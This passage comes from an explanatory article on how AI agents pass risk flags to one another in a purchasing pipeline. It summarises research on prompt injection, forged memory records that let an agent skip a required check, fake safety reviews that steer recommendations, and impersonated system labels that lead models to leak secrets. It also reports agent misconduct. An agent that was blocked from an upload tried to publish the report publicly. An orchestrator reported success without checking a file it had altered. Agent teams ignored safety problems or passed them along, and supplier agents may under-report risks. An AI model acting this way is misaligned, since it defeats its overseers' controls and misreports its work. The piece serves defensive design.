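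Stating the penalties for mistakes and for escalating helped if the model also had room to reason. When the penalty for a mistake was four times the penalty for escalating, GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and escalating 65% of the time by default and 87% of the time with the penalties stated and more reasoning. A version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to do the calculation was right almost every time. But the prompt gave it the accuracy figure, so it only had to multiply and compare, which ordinary code does with less compute. Without that figure, the model made one up and was right about 84% of the time.

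Many of the models in these two studies are small or have since been replaced, so the exact figures may be out of date, but the case for a fixed rule also has other support. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that a check in the harness runs every time, whatever the model has concluded, and that hostile text in the model's context can't switch it off. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls a rule that exists only in a prompt a "Pretty Please" request. Both papers accept that prompt rules are useful as guidance.

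A fixed rule doesn't have to slow the work down. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), checks run just before an action raised both task success and safety, because the blocked actions would have silently corrupted data the agent needed to finish the task.

If the harness blocks one tool, the agent may try another. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, until a classifier stopped it. If the harness holds a payment to a supplier, the hold has to cover every tool that can move money.

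The two approaches can work together. A model could read the evidence and suggest how to settle the question, while code decides whether the payment may go ahead in the meantime. Anthropic's auto mode divides the work similarly. A classifier judges most actions, but some categories, such as sending secrets outside the company, are off limits however the agent justifies them. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

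### When one subagent contradicts another

In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (September 2026) present TrustFork, a benchmark that tests what a model orchestrator does when its subagents disagree. They built its 1,890 tasks from 30 AgentCanary scenarios, including injected web pages and malicious add-ons. They tested 16 systems, each pairing one of eight orchestrator models with one of three harnesses.

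The orchestrator can't open or change files itself, so it works through four subagents. One has a dangerous private instruction, such as to ignore security or carry out the attack. The other three work for the user. None of the subagents has a risk-flag field, so any warning arrives as part of an ordinary response.

When another subagent contradicted a risky response, the orchestrator still adopted the response or let the subagent that gave it act in 72.0% of cases, averaged across the 16 systems. The rate ranged from 48.0% to 100.0%. GPT-5.6-Sol was among the better orchestrators, at 48.6% in one harness and 55.4% in another.

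The 72% rate covers only runs in which a contradiction appeared, so it isn't the share of attacks that succeeded. Even when the orchestrator had to consult all four subagents, 48.8% of tasks produced no contradiction. Mao and colleagues count 760 runs, under 3% of the total, in which a subagent kept its authority after being contradicted. Kimi-K3 overrode contradictions in 92.0% of cases, yet its runs ended with the least harm of any system.

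Consulting more subagents helped less than one might expect. Requiring the orchestrator to consult all four, rather than letting it choose how many, reduced how often it adopted unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%, but the share of tasks in which the risk spread fell by only about five percentage points. When all four were consulted and one recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

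One run shows how an orchestrator can overlook a suspected injection. The user wanted notes from a web page about computer chips, and the page contained a hidden instruction to change a phone number in a contacts file. One subagent identified the instruction as an injection. Another had already changed the number, and the orchestrator then had that subagent write the notes. The notes were good, so the orchestrator reported success, though nobody had checked the contacts file.

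The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected course before the first action, and in 56.5% when it did so afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the agents undid the harm in only 3.9% of cases. A harness should therefore collect the subagents' responses before it lets any of them act. In the factory, the reader and the analyst should both report before the payment agent starts.

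### Displayed identity and three defences

Each subagent in TrustFork has a label that can show its model, whether it is a top-tier or cheaper model, or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's model family. In some tasks, the labels are hidden or false. The orchestrator obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and 74.6% with reversed ones. The agents followed the risky subagent's advice in 18.1% of tasks with true family labels and 25.3% with reversed ones.

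False labels also weakened the effect of a warning. After contradicting evidence arrived, swapping the displayed model labels raised adoption of the risky response from 58.0% to 69.9%. In the paper's paired examples, however, the underlying models changed along with the labels, so part of these differences may come from the models.

Mao and colleagues tested three defences with Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator. The harness could hide the labels, prove they were genuine, or force a check before any change to the files. The table shows how much harm remained at the end, on a scale from 0 to 100.

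| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hide the labels | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Prove the labels genuine | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check before acting | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Hiding the labels was the most consistent defence across the benchmark's eight measures, improving 20 of 24 results. Orchestrators in all three harnesses became better at noticing risks and reassigning work after new evidence, but final harm fell in only one. Proving the labels genuine increased the harm in all three, which Mao and colleagues attribute to the labels becoming more credible. A genuine label shows which model a subagent runs on, but not whether someone has given it a dangerous goal.

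In the OpenClaw harness, the forced check made six of the eight measures worse. OpenClaw often failed to return subagents' responses to the orchestrator, and a safer response was visible in only 20.0% of its tasks. In OpenCode, the check improved six measures but increased the time per task from 153 to 341 seconds.

### Warnings that nobody owns

An agent can also see a problem and decide that fixing it is someone else's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents built on the same model. The study used five Anthropic models, and each task had two conflicting goals.

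In the main task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could meet both goals on the test data. A manager divided the work among eight coders, who each wrote one part.

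With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

A model then read the records of each run to look for the cause. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they discovered fewer failures. When an agent saw that the program was missing patients, it was also less likely to try to fix the problem. Some agents passed the problem to a colleague, some argued that it didn't need fixing, and others ignored it. Differences in testing, discovery and attempted repairs statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so this doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

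Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways of organising the team. One required coders to escalate any safety concern to the manager, who would decide what to do. This is similar to a risk flag, but it didn't close the gap. One likely reason is that the rule only helps after someone notices a problem, and agents in the ordinary teams discovered harm in an average of 27% of runs. The manager also couldn't edit the program, so it had to assign any repair as another task.

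Appointing one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change anyone's files. The researchers also had the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points, across all five models. For the news task, the safety score is the share of recommended articles that aren't misinformation.

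| Arrangement | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Specification and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

On the sepsis task, the specification and the lead together brought teams up to the single agent's level. The specification seems to have made the agents more cautious without making them test more. Raising the safety score by catching more cases also meant treating more patients and spending more money.

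The results for the news recommender are weaker. The lead alone made almost no difference on average, and the combination closed about two-thirds of the gap. Differences in testing, discovery and repair explained only 16% of the gap, which could be due to chance. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on sepsis, had the smallest here, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict from one task how a team will behave on another.

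The third set of tasks was writing consulting proposals, some for ordinary clients and some for clients who wanted help with things like evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did. When an ethics lead outside the chain of command had authority over the whole team, the team's proposals were more ethical than the single agent's, and they were most ethical when the team also had a written specification. The gap between teams and single agents was less consistent for Opus 4.7 and smaller for the other models. The researchers didn't test escalation to a manager on these tasks.

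These results suggest that the factory should give each kind of flag an owner who can act on it. A warning that an order would overfill the solvent store should go to whoever runs the store, and that person should be able to cancel the order. Someone also has to look for problems that no agent flags.

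## Forged flags and who should be trusted

If a person or a rule acts on every flag, anyone who can fake or delete a flag gains some control over the purchase.

### Four ways to deceive a receiver

A false all-clear removes a check. The factory's harness holds payment on any offer with an open injection flag, so the intruder wants supplier C's record to arrive marked "nothing found" or with a note that someone has already confirmed the account number.

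A false alarm can stop work. An intruder who can write flags could put one on every offer, and the factory would run short of solvent while the purchasing office checked them by phone. The flood of flags would also tire the people who check them, which would help the intruder hide a real attack.

False alarms can also steer a choice. False flags against only suppliers A and B would make C the obvious choice, even though nobody has said anything in C's favour.

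Finally, an intruder can remove a true flag in transit, as when the reader raises the right warning and a compromised analyst deletes it. This has the same effect as a false all-clear but needs a different defence, because a deleted flag leaves nothing to inspect. The harness can detect the deletion only if it requires a report on every offer and treats a missing report as a fault.

### The evil bit

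*The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003) is an April Fools' joke written in the format of an internet standard. It proposes a self-reported risk flag for the whole internet. Data crosses the internet in packets, and each packet has a header of control information with one unused bit. The sender sets this "evil" bit to 1 if the packet is part of an attack and to 0 if it is harmless. Firewalls must drop every packet marked 1 and must not drop any packet marked 0.

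The joke works because no attacker would set the bit. More generally, an all-clear is informative only if hostile sources send it less often than harmless ones. If *O* is the odds that a page is hostile before an all-clear arrives, the odds afterwards are

$$O'=O\times\frac{\Pr(\text{all-clear}\mid\text{hostile})}{\Pr(\text{all-clear}\mid\text{clean})}.$$

With the evil bit, attackers and everyone else send 0 every time, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. In the example of 1,000 supplier pages, the factory's reader cleared 20% of the hostile pages and 95% of the clean ones, so the fraction is about 0.21. Hostile pages make up 2% of all pages but only 0.4% of the cleared ones. But if every hostile page could capture the reader and make it report "nothing found", 20 of the 951 cleared pages would be hostile, or 2.1%, which is slightly more than the 2% among all pages.

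An all-clear is therefore some evidence of safety if it comes from the factory's own reader and attackers rarely take control of that reader, but it is no evidence if an attacker wrote it.

Bellovin also jokingly calls it "axiomatic" that all attackers are outside the firewall, and so forbids computers inside it from setting the bit. A developer who assumes that the pipeline's own agents can't carry an attack makes the same mistake. Another of Bellovin's jokes is that wrongly setting the bit to 1 could cause a denial of service. In an agent pipeline, a false alarm can likewise stop work.

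### Forged all-clears in an agent's memory

Agents on long tasks keep notes in an outside store and reread them before each step. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) studies an attack in which someone with write access, for example through a hijacked plug-in, adds false records of the agent completing a required safety check. The agent treats these records as its own history and skips the check. In one of the paper's three test scenarios, the agent must confirm a purchase with the user before completing it.

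Without a defence, obvious forgeries worked in every trial on all three models. An existing filter that scores the wording of each note stopped all of them, but reworded forgeries still succeeded in all 300 trials on GPT-4o, 297 of 300 on GPT-4o-mini and 133 of 300 on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Rahman and Kim argue that stronger models are easier to fool this way because they understand subtle hints. Three models, all now old, are too few to establish that trend.

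Their own defence ignores what the notes say. Whenever a safety check runs, the code that carries it out adds an entry to a separate log. If the agent proposes to skip a check, the harness looks for a log entry showing that the same check ran on the same item. If it finds none, it runs the check. Each entry *i* ends with an authentication code:

$$m_i=\text{HMAC}_k(a_i\,\|\,x_i\,\|\,s_i\,\|\,m_{i-1})$$

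Here $a_i$ is the action, $x_i$ is the item, $s_i$ is the step number and $m_{i-1}$ is the previous entry's code. HMAC is a standard function whose result nobody can calculate without the secret key *k*, which only the trusted code holds. Altering an entry or deleting one from the middle breaks the chain. None of 1,440 attacks succeeded against this defence, and it never blocked a legitimate skip in the tests. The wording filter blocked 33% to 50% of legitimate operations.

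The log protects only the checks that a developer connects to it. Its entries also have no field for a check's result, so the factory would have to add one to distinguish a phone call that confirmed supplier C's account number from one that didn't.

If someone removes the newest entries from a chain like this, the harness can't detect it unless it keeps a count of entries somewhere else. Losing entries from a log of completed checks is harmless because the harness just repeats those checks, but losing a warning would let the payment go through.

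### Fabricated warnings that steer a choice

*Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy et al., 2026) tested whether false safety warnings could steer an agent's choice. Models had to recommend a travel service, such as a taxi driver or a surf school, using a page of reviews. A quarter of the reviews were fakes that reported a hazard at the legitimate providers and recommended a fictitious company. The fakes looked like ordinary reviews and gave the model no instructions.

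The table compares how often the model recommended the fictitious company for different kinds of planted text. For the last two columns, the researchers multiplied that rate by the share of planted text that each of two commercial detectors let through.

| Planted text | No detector | Behind ProtectAI's detector | Behind Lakera Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| False safety warnings | 60.4% | 60.4% | 47.1% |
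| Injected commands | 66.0% | 35.7% | 10.6% |
| Complaints of unethical conduct | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Praise for the fictitious company only | 6.8% | Not measured | Not measured |
| None | 0.7% | Not measured | Not measured |

The false warnings worked almost as often as commands when there was no detector. Detectors look for text that tries to give orders, so when one was in place, the false warnings worked 1.7 to 4.4 times as often as commands.

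Complaints of unethical conduct worked no better than praise, so the models weren't responding to just any accusation. A reported hazard usually led the model to rule out the legitimate providers, which left the fictitious company. Zendel and colleagues attribute this to the models having learned to avoid harm, though they didn't test which part of training produces this behavior.

Susceptibility ranged from 22.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 86.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Most of the six models are small or cheap, so stronger ones might do better. The researchers also tested four browser assistants on a live page, with 20 trials each. Microsoft's Copilot in Edge and Brave's assistant recommended the fictitious company every time, Perplexity's Comet in 60% of trials, and OpenAI's Codex browser in 20%.

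Adding one instruction removed most of the effect. The instruction was to treat a safety claim as unverified if only a small minority of sources made it, or if the accounts making it closely resembled one another. The model could mention such a claim but needed independent support before ruling out a provider because of it. Across 450 answers from three models, the attack's success rate fell from 68.4% to 3.6%. The models still mentioned the hazard in 98.4% of answers, but they ruled out a legitimate provider in only 4.0%, down from 90.9%.

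These attackers did not adapt to the rule. An attacker who knew about it could spread the claim over more accounts and sites so that it appeared to have independent support. The rule also delays true warnings. If one customer is the first to notice that a supplier's drums leak, the agent can't exclude that supplier until someone else reports the problem. Zendel and colleagues did not measure how much harm such delays would cause.

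In the factory's pipeline, a false warning of this kind could be a set of fake reviews claiming that supplier A's drums leak. If the reader then raises a harm flag against A, the flag is false even though the reader reported what it found and nobody altered the flag. The `evidence` field should therefore show that the claim rests on customer reviews. The harness could then have someone look for an official recall notice or ask A for a test certificate before it drops the offer.

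### What signatures and attestation prove

Reid and colleagues describe signing a record as adding a cryptographic mark that requires a particular key to make but that anyone can check. If the reader's harness signs each record, the factory can tell that the record came from that harness and hasn't been changed since. A compromised analyst could no longer change "suspected injection" to "nothing found" without invalidating the signature.

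The harness signs whatever the model writes, so a valid signature doesn't show that the record is true. An all-clear from a captured reader gets a valid signature too. Rahman and Kim found the same weakness in systems that sign each note in an agent's memory, where a hijacked plug-in with permission to write can produce false notes with valid signatures. Reid and colleagues point out that a company that signs a record of its agent's actions commits itself to the record's accuracy but does not prove that the actions took place.

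A flag with a valid signature can also be out of date. If the reader cleared supplier C's page on Monday and the intruder altered the page on Tuesday, Monday's all-clear would still pass the signature check. The signed part should therefore include the flag's id, the time, and a digital fingerprint of the page the reader saw. Sites that others can edit carry this risk. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, a security flaw let anyone change existing posts, including ones an agent had already vetted.

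Attestation applies signatures to identity. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, describes an addition to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in which each server publishes a signed document with its name and the sensitivity of data it is cleared to handle. Before the first tool call, the harness checks that:

- the signing key is on the harness's own list and hasn't expired;
- the key's owner has authority to grant that level of clearance;
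- the signature is valid;
- the clearance is high enough for the data involved;
- the document covers the server's web address, if it names any addresses.

The second check prevents a server from promoting itself, since a valid signature fails if the signer can't grant the level claimed. The operator also lists the permitted tools for each admitted server, and the harness refuses any other call before it reaches the network.

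Metere, whose company ships this system, acknowledges that an admitted server can still misbehave with the tools it is allowed to offer, and that the system doesn't inspect the content passing through it. The design also has no way yet to revoke a single clearance. For the factory, attestation could show that a message came from supplier C's real server. But the intruder altered the page on that server, so the false account number would arrive with genuine credentials. Proof of identity can even increase harm, as verified model labels did slightly in TrustFork.

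### A channel that retrieved text cannot write to

Signatures don't help if the receiver mistakes part of a web page for a flag. Many systems paste retrieved documents, source labels and safety rules into a single prompt, and the model receives all of it as text. *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation* (Zhu, 2026) studies documents that exploit this with lines that look like the system's own labels, such as "source status: verified", but don't tell the model to do anything.

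In the tests, a system instruction told models not to reveal exact values that looked like passwords. A user then pressed them to copy a line containing a dummy password. The table shows how often three of the models revealed it, with and without false labels in the document.

| Model | Without false labels | With false labels |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.5% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 53.0% | 91.5% |
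| Gemini 3.1 Pro Low | 0% | 10.5% |

GPT-5.5 was much more resistant, and in a related experiment it revealed the value in an average of 1.2% of cases with false labels. Zhu measured leaked secrets, so these figures don't show how often a model would accept a forged risk flag. But in both cases, the model mistakes an outsider's text for a label from the system.

The harness should therefore keep flags in a record that only its own code can create. It can store a page's text in one field of that record, as long as it never searches that text for flags. If supplier C's page contained a perfect imitation of a `risk_flag` with the value "cleared", the harness would store it as quoted text and check the real field to decide whether to hold the payment.

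That decision has to stay in code, because an orchestrator model that reads both the page and the flag could still mistake one for the other. The Frontier Model Forum calls the harness a natural control point, since an agent's actions pass through it. The Forum also advises developers not to rely on detection alone and to place fixed limits outside the agent's reasoning.

A protected channel stops a page from writing a flag directly, but the page can still persuade the reader to write one, which is how the fake reviews would work.

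### The dispute over untrusted hints

MCP's designers had to decide how to handle claims that may be deliberately false. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers raised the problem when he reviewed the original proposal for tool hints. He thought the hints would be very useful if a client could trust them, but wondered how a client would use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a display title.

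As a compromise, the specification defines every annotation as a hint, instructs clients to distrust hints by default, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them. The current version, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), keeps the rule about distrust. In practice, most clients trust every server the user has installed equally.

Hosmer's rule sacrifices little safety for MCP's existing hints. Their defaults are already cautious, so an honest hint from an untrusted server could only have made a client less cautious. The drawback is extra confirmation prompts for harmless tools.

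Run-time risk flags are different because a harness can't assume the worst by default. If it treated every supplier's page as hostile, it would never buy anything, so ignoring a warning about one page means losing information. An untrusted warning can be useful if it triggers a check that doesn't depend on the warning's source, which partly answers Spahr-Summers's question. The Model Context Protocol blog similarly says that software applying security policies can use hints that aren't fully trustworthy if it compares them with other signals. For example, a stranger's warning about supplier C's account number could prompt the harness to compare the number with the factory's approved list, which takes almost no effort.

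### Who to trust, and in which direction

The table suggests how the factory could treat flags from five sources, depending on whether a flag raises or lowers caution.

| Source | A warning, which raises caution | An all-clear, which lowers caution |
|---|---|---|
| The factory's own model | Hold or check the item | Accept for cheap, reversible steps; never as the only reason to release a payment |
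| The model provider's classifier | Hold or check the item | Use it to decide what to check first, according to its measured miss rate |
| The harness | Enforce it | Accept for facts that its code has checked, such as a match with the approved list |
| Another organisation's agent | Make a cheap check, with a limit on how many it can trigger | Require independent evidence |
| Retrieved content | Treat as an unverified claim and look for independent support | Ignore |

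The first two rows are similar, but the model and the classifier can fail in different ways. An all-clear from both is therefore better evidence than an all-clear from only one, provided they don't miss the same attacks.

The harness gets the most trust because it is ordinary code, which doesn't follow instructions in an attacker's text. That trust covers only what the code checked. A match with the approved list shows that the factory has approved the account, but not that the solvent is the right grade. The agents must also be unable to edit the harness or its log.

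Another organisation can strengthen its agent's all-clear by having a third party vouch for it. Reid and colleagues describe cryptographic claims that prove a fact, such as that an account has "sufficient funds", without revealing the balance. A bank could similarly confirm that an account belongs to supplier C. The factory would then rely on the bank rather than on C's sales agent.

The table follows the common rule that warnings need less trust than all-clears. The rule makes sense when a false warning costs a 20-dollar phone call and a false all-clear loses 5,600 dollars. Zendel and colleagues' results show that it fails when the agent responds to a warning by ruling out a supplier, because the warning then also helps every other supplier. False flags against A and B make the agent more cautious about those two, but C wins the order without extra scrutiny.

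How much trust a flag needs should therefore depend on what the receiver does with it. An unverified warning is a reasonable basis for adding a check. Removing an option should require evidence about as strong as the factory would require before skipping a check. Holding A's offer also needs care, because C may win the sale if the order is urgent. In that case, the harness should run the same checks on C before paying.

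Even warnings that only add a check can do harm in large numbers. If an outside agent sends 500 false warnings and each leads to a 20-dollar call, the factory loses 10,000 dollars. A separate limit for each outside source would cap the cost and keep any one source from crowding out the factory's own flags. Once a source reaches its limit, the harness could fall back on comparisons that code can make for free.

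### Incentives to under-report

An agent that works for another company may have a reason not to report risks. Reid and colleagues describe agents that misrepresent their position to secure a deal, for example by claiming to have finished a job when they haven't. Economists call such costless, unverifiable claims cheap talk. A supplier's sales agent may be engaging in it when it reports "nothing found", since a warning about its own offer might lose the order.

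Suppose that staying silent about a problem earns the supplier an extra *G* dollars on average. If a hidden problem comes to light with probability *q* and then costs the supplier a penalty *F*, silence pays when

$$G>qF.$$

If silence is worth 500 dollars and the factory discovers one hidden problem in ten, the penalty has to exceed 5,000 dollars before honesty pays. Better detection has the same effect as a larger penalty. If the factory discovered half of the hidden problems, the break-even penalty would be 1,000 dollars.

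If the factory penalized only misses, the supplier's agent could protect itself by flagging everything, which would make its flags useless. The factory therefore has to count false alarms too.

The agent doesn't need to understand any of this. Its developer might train it on completed sales or keep the version that sells the most. The honesty training described earlier could help with models the factory controls, but the factory can't train a supplier's agent.

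### Scoring an emitter on its past flags

The Brier score, defined earlier as the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, penalises both under-reporting and over-reporting. If a problem has a true probability *p* and the emitter reports *r*, its expected score is

$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=p(1-p)+(r-p)^2.$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the second is smallest when *r* equals *p*. An emitter therefore gets the lowest possible score by reporting its actual estimate.

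However, the incentive is weak for small risks. When the true risk is 10%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.09, and a report of zero has an expected score of 0.10. The factory would have to charge more than 50,000 dollars per point for that 0.01 difference to outweigh a 500-dollar gain from silence. The score is better suited to deciding how much to believe an emitter than to deciding how much to pay it.

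Scoring also requires the factory to learn what happened. It usually finds out whether a flag was correct because someone checks, but it rarely finds out about a miss unless it also inspects a random sample of unflagged items. In the example of 1,000 pages, about 0.4% of the unflagged pages were hostile, so a sample of 100 would have a 35% chance of including at least one. The factory would need to inspect about 700 for a 95% chance.

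Planting test pages is faster. If the reader flags 40 of 50 harmless imitations of known attacks, its miss rate is about 20%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 33%. This measures performance only on attacks like those in the test, so the factory would still need some random inspections to find new kinds of attack.

A track record is useful only if it stays attached to the right agent. Reid and colleagues note that reputation systems depend on persistent identity, because an agent with a bad record could otherwise return under a new name. Signed identity helps with this, though it proves nothing about any single flag. A change of model should reset much of the record, even if the agent keeps its name, because the new model may have quite different miss and false-alarm rates.

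An agent can build up trust over many dealings and then defect when the stakes are highest, which Reid and colleagues call last-mile betrayal. If a supplier's agent has been honest about fifty 100-dollar orders, that is little evidence of how it would behave on a 50,000-dollar one. The factory should let an agent's good record reduce checks only for orders similar in size to those in the record.

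### Who answers for an ignored flag

Suppose an outside data company runs the reader. The reader flags supplier C's account number, the factory's orchestrator pays anyway, and the money disappears. The data company says it sent a warning, but the factory says it never received one, or that the field meant something else.

Reid and colleagues call the underlying problem a broken attribution chain: each company keeps its own logs, and nobody can combine them to reconstruct what happened. They recommend that the companies share a way of identifying agents, keep a common log that reveals tampering, and each sign the records of their own agents' actions. The factory's harness should also sign a receipt for each risk flag it receives. The data company could then prove that a flag arrived, and the factory could prove which flags it never received.

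The companies also have to agree in advance on what a flag means. Reid and colleagues warn that even with a shared format, a field labelled "authorised" can mean different things on each side. If "suspected injection" obliges the factory to stop the payment, the contract should say so. Reid and colleagues also recommend clauses that name an arbitrator, set standards of evidence and allow time to cancel valuable deals. Time to cancel matters most for payments, because neither company can reverse a completed transfer alone.

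One workable division would make the emitter responsible for raising and delivering the flag, and the receiver responsible once it has signed the receipt. This fits the Frontier Model Forum's view that developers, deployers, tool providers and users should each answer for the parts of a system they control. But it would give the data company a reason to flag every doubtful page and pass responsibility to the factory. The contract could discourage this by setting a maximum false-alarm rate, which the companies could check against the common log.

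Settling who pays doesn't warn other buyers who may have read supplier C's altered page. Each buyer sees only its own transactions, so Reid and colleagues recommend requiring companies in a shared system to report incidents to one another. The factory's report would itself be a warning from another organisation, so the other buyers should check C's account number against their own records before dropping C as a supplier.
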